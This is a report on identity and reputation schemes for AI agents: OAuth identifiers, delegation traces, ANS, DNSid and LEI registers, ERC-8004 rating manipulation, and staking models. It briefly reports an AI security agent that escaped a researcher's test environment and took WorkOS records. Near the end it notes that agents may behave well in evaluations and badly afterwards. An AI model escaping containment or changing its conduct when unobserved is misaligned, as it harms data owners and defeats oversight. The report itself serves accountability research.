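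Every copy of the software can then show the same address, so a hotel can't tell from the address alone which instance it is dealing with. According to IETF minutes (2026), the OAuth group discussed a proposal in June to keep the instance's identifier separate from the software's, and asked whether the workload group's identifiers could be used for this.

The two groups held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan describes a discussion but reports no decision, and expects that choosing what information to send about an agent will be at least as hard as building the means to send it. The underlying dispute is whether a service should treat a client as a product, a lasting agent or a single run, and OAuth's older identifiers often leave this unclear.

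*Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft with authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that a platform give each agent it hosts an opaque identifier and never reassign it to another agent. A service decides once to trust the platform, and then doesn't turn away the platform's agents merely because they are new. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it doesn't settle how an agent proves that it acts for a traveller.

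### Tracing authority between companies

When an agent acts for someone else, the receiving service needs a record of who authorized the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample credential therefore lists the user and the agent in order. Each subagent adds itself to the end of the list, and nobody may remove an earlier name. This record can be interrupted where an older service accepts only a cookie or an API key. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the plans in May, asked for guidance on such cases.

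In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject that month, because existing logs don't connect a user's wishes, the authority given and the resulting actions across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July (IETF, history of *AUDIT*, 2026) but scheduled a session for November. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover and ruled out presentations of particular solutions, so a finished standard is still some way off.

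The trace also removes some of the privacy that short-lived credentials provide. If the airline and the hotel receive the same trace identifier, they can link the two bookings. A list of everyone who forwarded the request reveals who took part, and the references between events reveal roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the trace identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service.

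### Dependence on the issuer

Per-task credentials make every agent depend on the system that issues them. In a comment on Hurst's post, Mark Novak points out that the service checking attestations would have to handle a very large number of requests and would probably need "six-nines reliability", which means 99.9999% uptime, or at most about 32 seconds of downtime a year. If the issuer went down for an hour, no agent could start a new task, and any 30-minute credential would expire before the issuer recovered. A company could keep emergency credentials with longer lifetimes, but those would be more useful to a thief.

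Hurst's proposal removes secrets from thousands of agents and concentrates them in one place, which is easier to guard, but a breach there would do much more damage. An attacker who took over the issuer could create valid credentials for agents that don't exist, and one who took over the orchestrator could use the logins it stores for every user.

Businesses outside the company also learn little from its private log. A hotel that sees a new random identifier for every booking is in much the same position as the players in Friedman and Resnick's game who must change names every round. The hotel can judge the operator by the conduct of all its agents, but a careful agent can't earn better terms than a careless one from the same company. The operator could sign a statement that an agent had made 1,000 bookings with only two complaints, but the hotel would have to trust the operator to count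 honestly.

The operator could instead give each registered agent a lasting identifier that is different at every hotel, like Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs. Each hotel could then build its own record of the agent, but a hotel dealing with the agent for the first time would still know nothing about the agent's past.

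## Public registers of agents

If every business knew an agent by the same public name, a hotel could check the history of an agent it had never dealt with. Most proposals for such names build on the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names like hotel.example into network addresses. Organisations already have names there, which registrars and registries administer.

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes a case in which nobody could tell who owned an agent. On 30 October 2026, an intruder took a large number of records from a tool used by the sales staff at WorkOS, which makes login software. WorkOS later said the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. The company learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read its first notice and came forward. Investigators could then match the evidence to their logs.

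A register would have helped only if the escaped agent had carried a registered name and shown it. Registers are more useful against agents that need other people's trust. In *ANS*, a GoDaddy presentation to the domain name industry, Bladel (2026) imagines a family whose AI agent books a holiday and takes payment. When the family reaches the airport, they have no tickets, and the money and the agent are gone.

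### A domain plus a version number

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, is one of the main backers of the Agent Name Service (ANS). *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes names such as ans://v1.0.0.booking.holidays.example. The last part is an ordinary domain name, which stays the same for as long as the owner keeps it. The software version number, v1.0.0, changes with every update. All copies running that version share the name, so the name does not identify an individual copy.

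A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. The agent then has an ordinary web certificate for the domain and an identity certificate for its full name, including the version. Industry rules bar public issuers from putting such a name in a web certificate, so a private issuer signs the identity certificate, and the shrinking lifetimes of web certificates don't apply to it. The authority also records each registration, renewal and revocation in a transparency log like those for web certificates.

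In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the authority also validated the legal entity behind the agent. The 2026 draft makes that check optional. An applicant needs only a domain, a version number, an address where others can reach the agent, and a key.

### What the other side can check

Before a traveller's agent pays booking.holidays.example, it can make up to three checks:

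1. It checks the web certificate, as a browser would.
2. It compares the certificate's hash with one that the domain's owner has published in DNS. This works only if the owner's DNS entries carry digital signatures, which many do not.
3. It checks a proof that the log contains the agent's registration, and that the certificate is the one on record there.

Courtney and colleagues call the first check alone bronze, the first two silver and all three gold. The levels describe how thoroughly the client checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. The seller can also ask the traveller's agent for its identity certificate. A separate token contains the traveller's permission to spend money.

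A fraudster can pass all three checks. In the draft's opening example, a payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, while an attacker runs a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. The attacker controls that domain and can therefore register an agent there. GoDaddy's design document, *Agent Name Service*, acknowledges that control of a domain does not prove which organisation is behind it, and relies on the impostor starting without the real supplier's history. The payment agent then has to distrust newcomers or demand evidence of the company's legal identity, and honest new suppliers face the burden on newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described.

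### One agent from registration to retirement

Suppose a travel company registers its booking agent. The authority gives the company a code to place on its website or in its DNS entries, to prove that it controls the domain. The authority then issues the identity certificate, writes the log entry and sends the company the DNS entries to publish. The agent starts with no history. A sample registration in the draft lasts seven months, and the company can renew its registration without changing the agent's name.

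In April the company updates the software and registers version 1.1.0. Even a one-line fix needs a new certificate and log entry, though a developer tool reduces the work to one command. The full name is new, but the domain stays the same and the new log entry points back to version 1.0.0. A rating service that files complaints by domain will carry the agent's history over, while one that files them by full name will start an empty record. Both versions can stay in use for as long as the company likes.

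The company chooses the version number itself. According to the design document, the number is a label with no cryptographic link to the running code.

In May an attacker breaks into the company's DNS account and points the agent's entry at a malicious page. Monitoring services compare live entries with the log, and the draft sets a target of detecting such a change within 24 hours. The authority may not act on a single monitor's report. Once enough monitors agree and the authority has confirmed the mismatch, it publishes a suppression notice, and search services drop the agent until the authority lifts the notice. If a version itself is faulty, the company permanently revokes it and registers the old code under a new number. The log keeps all of this under the same domain, so the agent's history also includes what the attacker did.

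The monitors check only DNS entries and published descriptions, so they would not detect an attacker planting instructions in an agent's memory or a company taking money for holidays it never books. The draft has no procedure to remove an agent for cheating someone, and it leaves dispute arbitration to a future paper.

In December the company retires the agent. The authority revokes the agent's certificates and lists the DNS entries to delete. The log entries remain, so an investigator can still find out which versions the company registered and when. The log never included bookings or complaints. If the company launches a successor at the same domain, a rating service can pass the old agent's record on to it, but a successor at a new domain starts without one.

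If the domain is sold, the old registration should end. The authority has to revoke it once it detects a new owner. To detect one, the authority repeats the domain check at each renewal and version change, monitors the public record of who holds the domain, and watches for a different provider registering an agent there.

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, describes a company that uses an AI agent to choose suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine, who is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues that ANS lets customers check whether an agent's ownership has changed. ANS could show the change if the domain passed to a new holder. But if the supplier bought the whole company that held the domain, every entry in the register could stay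 the same.

### Naming the company instead of the domain

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an international code for an organisation that stays the same whichever domain the organisation uses. Suppose the travel company receives 50 complaints at holidays.example and reopens as sunbreaks.example. If both ANS registrations include its LEI, a rating service can add the complaints to the new agent's record. But the LEI field is optional, so a company that wants a clean start can leave it empty.

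GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, also has a verifiable version, a signed credential. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that applies this credential to agents making payments. The credential is supposed to show who sent the agent, what it may do and for how long. The organisation's name can therefore last for decades while the agent's authority lasts for one purchase. A private traveller has no LEI, so the scheme could name the operator of the traveller's agent but not the traveller.

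### The project Vint Cerf joined

Vint Cerf co-designed TCP/IP, the protocol that connects the internet's separate networks. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, then a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital. Identity Digital spun the work out in September as a company called Known.

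*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes a design that gives each agent a domain name and ties it to an "accountable entity", which must be a person or organisation, not another agent. The entity signs a short DNS entry that points to the agent's keys, its current status and a log. The agent's key must countersign the first log entry, so nobody can claim an agent without access to that key. Later log entries record key changes, revocation, retirement and moves to another name.

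The log is most useful when an agent is no longer running. In Ihsanullah's example, an agent signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know who was responsible for the agent and which key was valid on the day it signed. The log shows who was accountable at the time, which the auditor couldn't learn from DNS because it shows only who controls a domain now.

An agent's name can be a meaningless string such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example. Ihsanullah calls the result "pseudonymity with pierceability". Casual observers can't see who owns the agent, and anyone who wants to find out may have to ask the registrar or go through a legal process. The owner stays hidden only if the accountable entity's domain doesn't identify them either, because the DNS entry points to that domain. When a platform runs agents for its customers, the platform is the accountable entity,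 and only its internal records connect an agent to a customer.

Only the accountable entity can sign a revocation, so a hostile log operator cannot revoke an honest agent. But a fraudster has no reason to revoke its own agent, so victims would have to persuade a registrar or a court to act against the domain.

Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German overview of the competing proposals, reports that Cerf has asked what authority an agent has, where that authority comes from, who is liable for its behaviour, and why anyone should trust it. DNSid deals with liability and leaves the rest to other systems.

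### Self-published keys and government agents

Groundmark has no central registration authority. As described in *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026), operators publish an agent's public key in their own DNS entries, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. An operator can add statements from outside services that have checked the operator's identity. Domain Brief reports that these services must disclose how they checked, which Noss considers the main difference from rival schemes.

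In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would cover agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports his concern that agencies, which used to give each user as little access as possible, now give agents everything they need to work independently. The government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across agencies. Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn. The proposal concerns access to government systems and would not give the public a register to search.

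| Scheme | Who may register | Who can strike an agent off | Who can see the party behind it | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Anyone who controls a domain | The registration authority, or the owner through it | Everyone sees the domain, and the company if it adds its LEI. The operator knows the customer | No |
| Verifiable LEI | Organisations | The credential's issuer, or the organisation by ending the agent's authority | Everyone sees the organisation | No |
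| DNSid | Anyone who controls a domain | The accountable entity. A registrar can suspend the domain | The registrar, and others through legal process. A platform knows its customers | No |
| Groundmark | Anyone who controls a domain | The operator, by deleting the key | Everyone sees the domain. Identity services know whom they checked | No |
| US intelligence proposal | Government agencies | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

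Courtney and colleagues expect registration to become compulsory. They cite Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and a request for comments from NIST, the US standards agency, but neither requires registration. Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a chatbot can tell them so in one sentence without having a registered name.

Commercial pressure may matter sooner. In the design document, a rating service gives higher scores to agents that supply more evidence about themselves, and those agents then appear higher in search results. Even if registration is voluntary, an operator that stays out of the register could find that few businesses deal with its agents.

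### Who is calling, and who is watching

Supporters value registers mainly because they let someone find the party responsible for an agent. Sine adds that without a shared standard, each large company will build its own system, and its agents will work best with its preferred shops and payment services.

How much a public name exposes users depends on whether it identifies a whole product or one user's agent. If a million travellers use one registered product, a hotel learns only which product is calling. If each traveller's agent has its own name, businesses can combine their records about that traveller, as with the permanent identifier in the booking example. A public name also makes it easy for sites to block visitors they don't want, including the bots Rescorla and Barnes wanted to protect, which test housing sites for discrimination.

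A client that asks the log for a proof reveals which agent it is about to deal with, as also happens with web certificates. The client can avoid this if the agent supplies the proof, but the ANS draft doesn't require agents to do so. Courtney and colleagues leave the privacy of searches to the companies that run search services.

DNSid's opaque names are a partial answer. Ihsanullah notes that they separate agents best if each agent has its own domain. A traveller who wanted one name for hotels, another for pharmacies and a third for recruiters would have to rent three domains, and a registrar that sold all three would know they belonged to the same person. The most private option also means the most domain sales. Identity Digital says it runs more than 34 million domains, according to Domain Brief.

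Critics also worry about the power this gives to registrars and registration authorities. If a domain expires and the owner repeatedly fails the check, an ANS authority revokes every agent registered there, even if the owner only missed a bill. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, quotes a backer from the network company Infoblox who promises "no gatekeeper", and the ANS rules do let anyone run an authority, a log or a rating service. But Courtney and colleagues list a network of several authorities as future work, and one company may run both the authority and the log used to check it. If the operators of an authority and its log colluded, they could forge entries. The proposed remedy is to publish the log's root hash on an outside ledger.

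Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the new identity systems will show a website who is visiting but not whether to let the visitor in. The designers agree that their systems don't settle this. Agent Name Service's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, leaves each application to decide what an agent may do, and Ihsanullah explicitly excludes judgments about whether an owner is reputable. Courtney and colleagues would leave those judgments to auditors and rating services, which need a stable name to attach their findings to. A name also gives the cheated family someone to complain to, if the domain leads to a real company.

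### What is running and what is a draft

ANS has the most working software. Since November 2025, developers have been able to test registration through an interface run by GoDaddy. The project also offers a registration authority, a log and a verifier that anyone can run on their own computer. However, CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. ANS formally became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, with 11 supporting organisations, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce.

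The specifications are unfinished. The project's home page describes its own specifications as drafts under active development. The April version of the ANS draft expired on 15 October, and the current DNSid draft expires on 31 December. The IETF held a special session in Vienna in July on how agents could find one another through DNS, but by September it had not formed a working group.

None of these systems has handled as many agents as its backers predict. Bladel expects more than a billion agents on the internet by 2030, about three times the number of domain names registered today. The ANS draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an authority. If a billion agents each released one new version a month, they would need about 1.4 million registrations an hour, which would require about 1,370 authorities working at the target rate.

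## An open market of agents: permanent numbers, public ratings and cheap exits

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, puts the names and ratings of AI agents in one public place, where anyone can add to them. No registrar can refuse or remove an agent. An agent's record can last as long as the blockchain does, but its owner can abandon the name and start again under a new one.

### Three registers without a gatekeeper

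De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025. Singh (2026) lists MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase as the organisations behind the proposal. It describes three registers, which are programs on the blockchain that anyone can use for a small network fee:

1. The identity register gives each new agent the next free number and a token that proves ownership. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and network addresses. The owner can change the file or transfer the token to somebody else.
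2. The reputation register stores clients' ratings of an agent, each with optional labels such as "uptime".
3. The validation register would store the verdicts of independent checkers, who might run an agent's job again or verify a cryptographic proof of it.

The first two registers opened on Ethereum in January 2026. In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) still listed the third as running only on test networks.

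Nobody can delete an entry's pointers and hashes from the blockchain. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, presents this permanence as a protection for audits. Clients can withdraw a rating, but it stays in the register, marked as revoked.

Suppose a booking agent registers under the number 41,207, takes deposits for 30 rooms, books none of them and disappears. The travellers' complaints stay under 41,207 permanently, but the owner opens a new blockchain account and registers the same software again under the number 50,986. Travellers who look up 50,986 find an agent with no ratings.

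Anyone can see which numbers belong to the same account, and often which account paid another's first fees. But nobody checks who the owners are, so no register connects an account to a person or company. Unless the agent has deposited a stake, the only sanction is a bad record attached to its number.

Clients also lose privacy. Many agents accept payment through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Each payment puts the payer's account, the recipient's account and the amount on the public blockchain. If a traveller's agent pays and rates a hotel, a clinic and a recruiter from one account, anyone can see all three transactions, and the traveller can't erase them. The agent could use a new account each time, but its ratings would then look as if they came from fake clients.

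### Mostly empty registrations

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how people use the registers. They collected every entry in the identity and reputation registers on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registers' launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files the entries pointed to and gathered data on fees and x402 payments.

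| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of the registrations are therefore placeholders. Owners can legitimately reserve a number before an agent is ready, but few came back to complete the registration. Of the Ethereum agents that got a file after registration, 92% got it within a day. BSC has many valid files, but most follow a template and offer no service. Across the three chains, only 0.9% of agents had a fairly complete file and an owner who was active after setting it up.

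On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents, up to 182 at a time, and the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. An owner with many numbers can switch to another after a scandal. Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation, however. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 numbers on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different accounts.

The registers have kept growing since the study. The live counter on ASPERN's analytics site, *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, shows 941,317 registrations by 703,467 owners, and 22% of the registrations have a readable file.

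### Ratings without customers

De Rossi and colleagues originally wanted an agent to authorise each client's feedback when it accepted a task. The version in use has no such step, so any account can rate any agent, except the accounts of the agent's owner and authorised operators.

If clients need an agent's permission to rate it, the agent can refuse those who seem likely to complain. If they don't, a competitor can give a bad rating to an agent it has never dealt with. Neither rule stops an owner from opening a second account and praising their own agent.

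Xiong and colleagues argue that a score is trustworthy only if its ratings measure the same thing, no small group can change it at will, each rating reflects a real transaction, and manipulation costs more than it can earn. The reputation register met none of these conditions.

Clients can enter almost any number under any label, so an average of the entries means little. On Base, 730 of the entries above 100 were revenue figures, while all 2,946 entries labeled "trade" were zero. On Ethereum, some clients who used the label "review" seemed to score agents out of five and others out of 100.

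The register's built-in summary is nevertheless an average, and it accepts values of up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating can move the average to any target τ. The attacker needs to enter

x = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, while a rating of zero from an honest client would reduce it only to 99.84.

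Capping each rating at 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect ratings. Raising the average of n ratings from m to τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with ten ratings that average 85 would need five perfect ratings to reach 90. Among agents with scores out of 100, the typical one needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and on each chain at least 68% needed five or fewer.

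Hardly any ratings came with evidence of a transaction. On Ethereum, 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, as did 99.3% on Base and practically 100% on BSC. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone with the type of payment that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but readers of the register can't tell them from people who were never customers.

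A false rating costs only the network fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, so a dollar buys about 18, 238 or 370 ratings, respectively.

Xiong and colleagues compare the fee for posting a false rating on Base with the payments that agents there had received. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the fee. The true totals may be higher, because many agents share an account or receive payments through a common escrow. But an attacker who manipulates a score doesn't collect the agent's past earnings, so the ratio shows that the fee is a weak deterrent, but not how much an attack would earn.

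### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain account needs money for its first fee, and the transfer that provides it is public. To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer, who first funded that account, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding came from the same original source, ignoring sources that were programs rather than ordinary accounts. They then removed the flagged ratings and recalculated every agent's score.

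| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A common funder doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. An exchange might send thousands of unrelated customers their first coins, and a platform might pay the first fees of all its users. The percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers that look suspicious, some of which may be genuine.

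In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour strengthens the suspicion. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

Among agents that still had some ratings after the removal, the flagged ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by about nine points on BSC and hardly changed them on Base. Xiong and colleagues think the patterns fit automated rating better than independent reviews, but they did not investigate whether anybody lost money by relying on the scores.

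Ethereum had the smallest share of flagged ratings, and its scores may be somewhat informative. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David analysed Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that more active agents tended to have better reputations after statistical adjustment, though this doesn't establish that activity was the cause.

The standard's designers expected Sybil attacks. They warn against averaging all reviewers' ratings and leave it to others to build services that identify credible reviewers. A hotel is much harder to fool if it counts only reviewers it already trusts, as with the trust graphs that start from the hotel. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

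### Repairs that leave the exit open

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and recommend six changes:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, and have search tools hide agents that fail it.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and have the register reject other values.
3. Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
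4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least count ratings with and without such evidence separately.
5. Make influence expensive, for instance with a stake that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.
6. Limit influence per principal instead of per account, by grouping reviewers who share a funder or a verified identity.

The second and third changes would stop one absurd number from ruining a score. The fourth would help less than it seems to, because an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees. This change would also tie every public opinion to a purchase.

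The last change deals with the underlying problem but reduces privacy the most. If the register groups reviewers by funder, it correctly treats a person who keeps separate accounts for hotels and clinics as one reviewer, but anyone else can use the same funding trail to link the two accounts.

None of the six changes would keep an owner from dropping a number with bad ratings. Owners may not need to drop it, because each blockchain has its own registers. Only 629 agents declared that they were on more than one chain. For the 159 with ratings on both BSC and Base, the scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated.

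*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would link an agent's numbers on different chains and combine their ratings. Penalties would stay on record even if the owner later removed the link. As a form of newcomer dues, it would also halve the score of an agent with a single rating and give full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings. But an owner who plans to cheat can register a second number and never link it to the first.

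### A good name can finance a larger theft

If owners can always leave, a rating system works only when they would rather stay. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model a single agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat its clients and start again.

An agent in the model has a score and a length of record, both between 0 and 1. Together they determine v, the amount of business clients bring it. An excellent score from three clients attracts less business than the same score from 3,000. An honest agent earns a fee f per unit of business and pays for the effort of good service out of that fee. A cheating agent takes a larger share θ of what clients have entrusted to it, but pays κR to re-enter the market. If it had to deposit a stake of κS per unit of business, it loses that too.

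Suppose an agent earns a fee of 5% of its business, can take 50% by cheating, and must then pay 10 to re-enter the market, with no stake to lose. With a business of 20, it earns 1 by honest work and 10 − 10 = 0 by cheating. Once a better reputation has increased its business to 100, honest work earns 5, but cheating earns 50 − 10 = 40.

A stake can remove the immediate gain. Let a be the cost per period of tying up one unit of money, such as the interest it would otherwise earn. Ignoring the cost of effort, honest work and cheating pay equally well in the current period if

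(θ − κS)v − κR = fv − aκSv.

Solving for the stake gives

κS = (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a).

The immediate temptation is greatest for the agent with the most business, so v here is the business that the best possible reputation attracts. With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, v = 100 and a = 0, the result depends on the cost of re-entry:

| Cost of re-entry (κR) | Stake per unit of business (κS) | Gain from cheating | Gain from honest work |
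|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 50 − 45 = 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 50 − 35 − 10 = 5 | 5 |

If new names are free, the agent has to deposit 45 instead of 35. In the model, the cost of re-entry includes rebuilding a business as well as registering a number. False ratings reduce that cost, and 1,000 of them cost $2.70 at the median fee on Base. A market whose clients believe the ratings therefore needs a stake closer to 0.45.

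The calculation is too lenient in one respect, because it leaves out the effort of honest work. If good service costs the agent 2 per period, honest work earns only 3, and the stake has to rise from 45 to 47 to reduce the gain from cheating to 3 as well.

### Adding future income

The one-period threshold also leaves out what the agent could earn later, which is the main reason to protect a reputation. The full model multiplies income by a factor β for each period of delay. If β is 0.95, an agent values 100 in the next period as much as 95 now. A steady income of fv per period is worth fv/(1 − β) in total.

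The table uses the same fee and the same share for the cheat, with no stake. It assumes that the record changes so slowly that business stays constant, and leaves out re-entry costs and later income under a new name:

| β | Business | Gain from cheating now | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

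As reputation improves, the impatient agent's advantage from cheating grows from 5 to 25, while the patient agent's advantage from honesty grows from 10 to 50. The advantage shifts from cheating to honesty where θ = f/(1 − β), which in this example means a β of 0.9. An agent that expects to leave the market soon, or that rarely has clients, has a low β, so a good reputation makes it more dangerous to deal with.

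Future income also reduces the stake a market needs. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a cheat can take 70% of business and the fee is 6%. Re-entry costs 5% of the largest possible business, tying up money costs 3% per period, and β is 0.9. If the largest possible business is set at 100, the one-period formula gives a required stake of about 61.

The model's formula for slowly changing records gives a much lower figure. Without a stake, an agent at the top gains 70 by cheating, loses 5 on re-entry and can expect about 0.5 from its tiny new business, for a net 65.5. Honest work earns 6 per period, worth 60 in total, so the agent cheats. With a stake of 10, cheating is worth only 55.5. Honest income falls to 5.7 per period because money is tied up in the stake, but its total value is still 57, so the agent stays honest. Under this formula, a stake of 10 is enough to keep agents honest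 at every level of reputation. Without a stake, cheating is more profitable than honest work once an agent's business exceeds about 45.

This result depends on how long a new name takes to attract business. *Tempting the Agent* compares the formula with a numerical solution of the full model. The two nearly match when the score and the length of record move a thousandth of the way to their new values each period. The difference grows as that share rises to a tenth or a fifth, and temptation no longer rises or falls steadily with reputation. A market where a new agent can quickly look established therefore needs a separate calculation.

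The numerical solution covers a grid of 300 scores by 300 record lengths, for several values of β and of the cost of tying up money. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the share of combinations in which cheating is profitable.

The same calculations compare two consequences of cheating. The agent either has to start again with almost no score or record, or keeps its name, receives the worst possible rating and carries on. Cheating generally left the agent better off in fewer cases when it had to start again.

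This result follows from how the model treats a bad rating and need not contradict the case for lasting names. If the newest rating counts for a tenth of the score, an agent with a score of 0.90 still has 0.81 after a theft, along with its long record. Clients keep coming, and the agent can cheat them again. Real clients might refuse to deal with a known thief at any score, and the name would then be worthless. A permanent number deters theft only if the market treats a theft as far more serious than one dissatisfied customer. The averages in the ERC-8004 register don't give a theft that extra weight, as the agent with 1,552 ratings shows.

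### What a stake costs honest agents

Honest agents have to deposit the stake too. If tying up money costs 4% per period in the example with free re-entry, the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.45/0.96, or about 0.47. An honest agent with a business of 100 then has about 47 tied up, at a cost of 1.9 per period, and its income falls from 5 to 3.1.

The loss of income can also lower the quality of service. The model predicts that if agents always remain honest, a larger stake never leads them to put in more effort and may lead them to put in less, because each additional client is worth less to them. Effort also tends to fall as an agent's score rises, because the agent has less left to gain, and to rise as its record grows, because a longer record makes a good score more profitable. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A market can also reduce the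 lost income by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

If tying up money costs more per period than 1 − β, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, because leaving the market frees it from that cost. When records change slowly, this effect never made an honest agent switch to cheating as long as the stake left honest work profitable. The model doesn't cover stakes so large that they use up the whole fee.

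ERC-8004 has no rules for forfeiting a stake and leaves them to whoever checks the work. A developer describes one set of rules, used by a system called AgentChain, in the thread *ERC-8004* on the standard's discussion forum. The client puts the payment in escrow, and the agent that takes the job deposits a stake and returns a result. Anyone may challenge the result within a set time. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation over several rounds. Eleven rounds are enough for a job with four billion steps. A program checks that one step, and the loser's stake goes to the winner.

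*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests other things an agent could forfeit, such as prepaid computing time or a payment the client holds back until someone verifies the work. Holding back the payment suits small operators better because they don't need savings to enter the market, though they have to wait for their money.

AgentChain can settle whether an agent ran a program correctly, because anyone can rerun the disputed step. But rerunning it doesn't show whether a traveller asked for twelve rooms or one, so in a market with no gatekeeper, the two sides of such a dispute still have to find a judge they both accept.

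## A constant name over an agent that changes

An operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name and ratings. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation therefore cannot govern language-model agents, however long the agents keep their names. They also think rating such agents does harm, because people will trust a high score that no longer describes the agent.

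### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent acts, others rate what it did, the ratings determine how much work it gets, and the prospect of losing work keeps it honest. They derive eight conditions for this loop from biology, game theory and economics, and argue that four features of language-model agents break them:

| Condition | What it requires | Features that break it |
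|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings are about the party that will act next | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
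| Observability | Others can learn what the agent did | Replaceable parts, switchable persona |
| Memory | The agent and the community both remember | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from punishments they see | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent's operator can change its model, instructions, tools or memory separately. Its persona can also change, because it comes from training and instructions. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona in the prompt made a model's output up to six times as toxic. An agent may also behave well during an evaluation and badly afterwards, so the behaviour others observe may not be typical.

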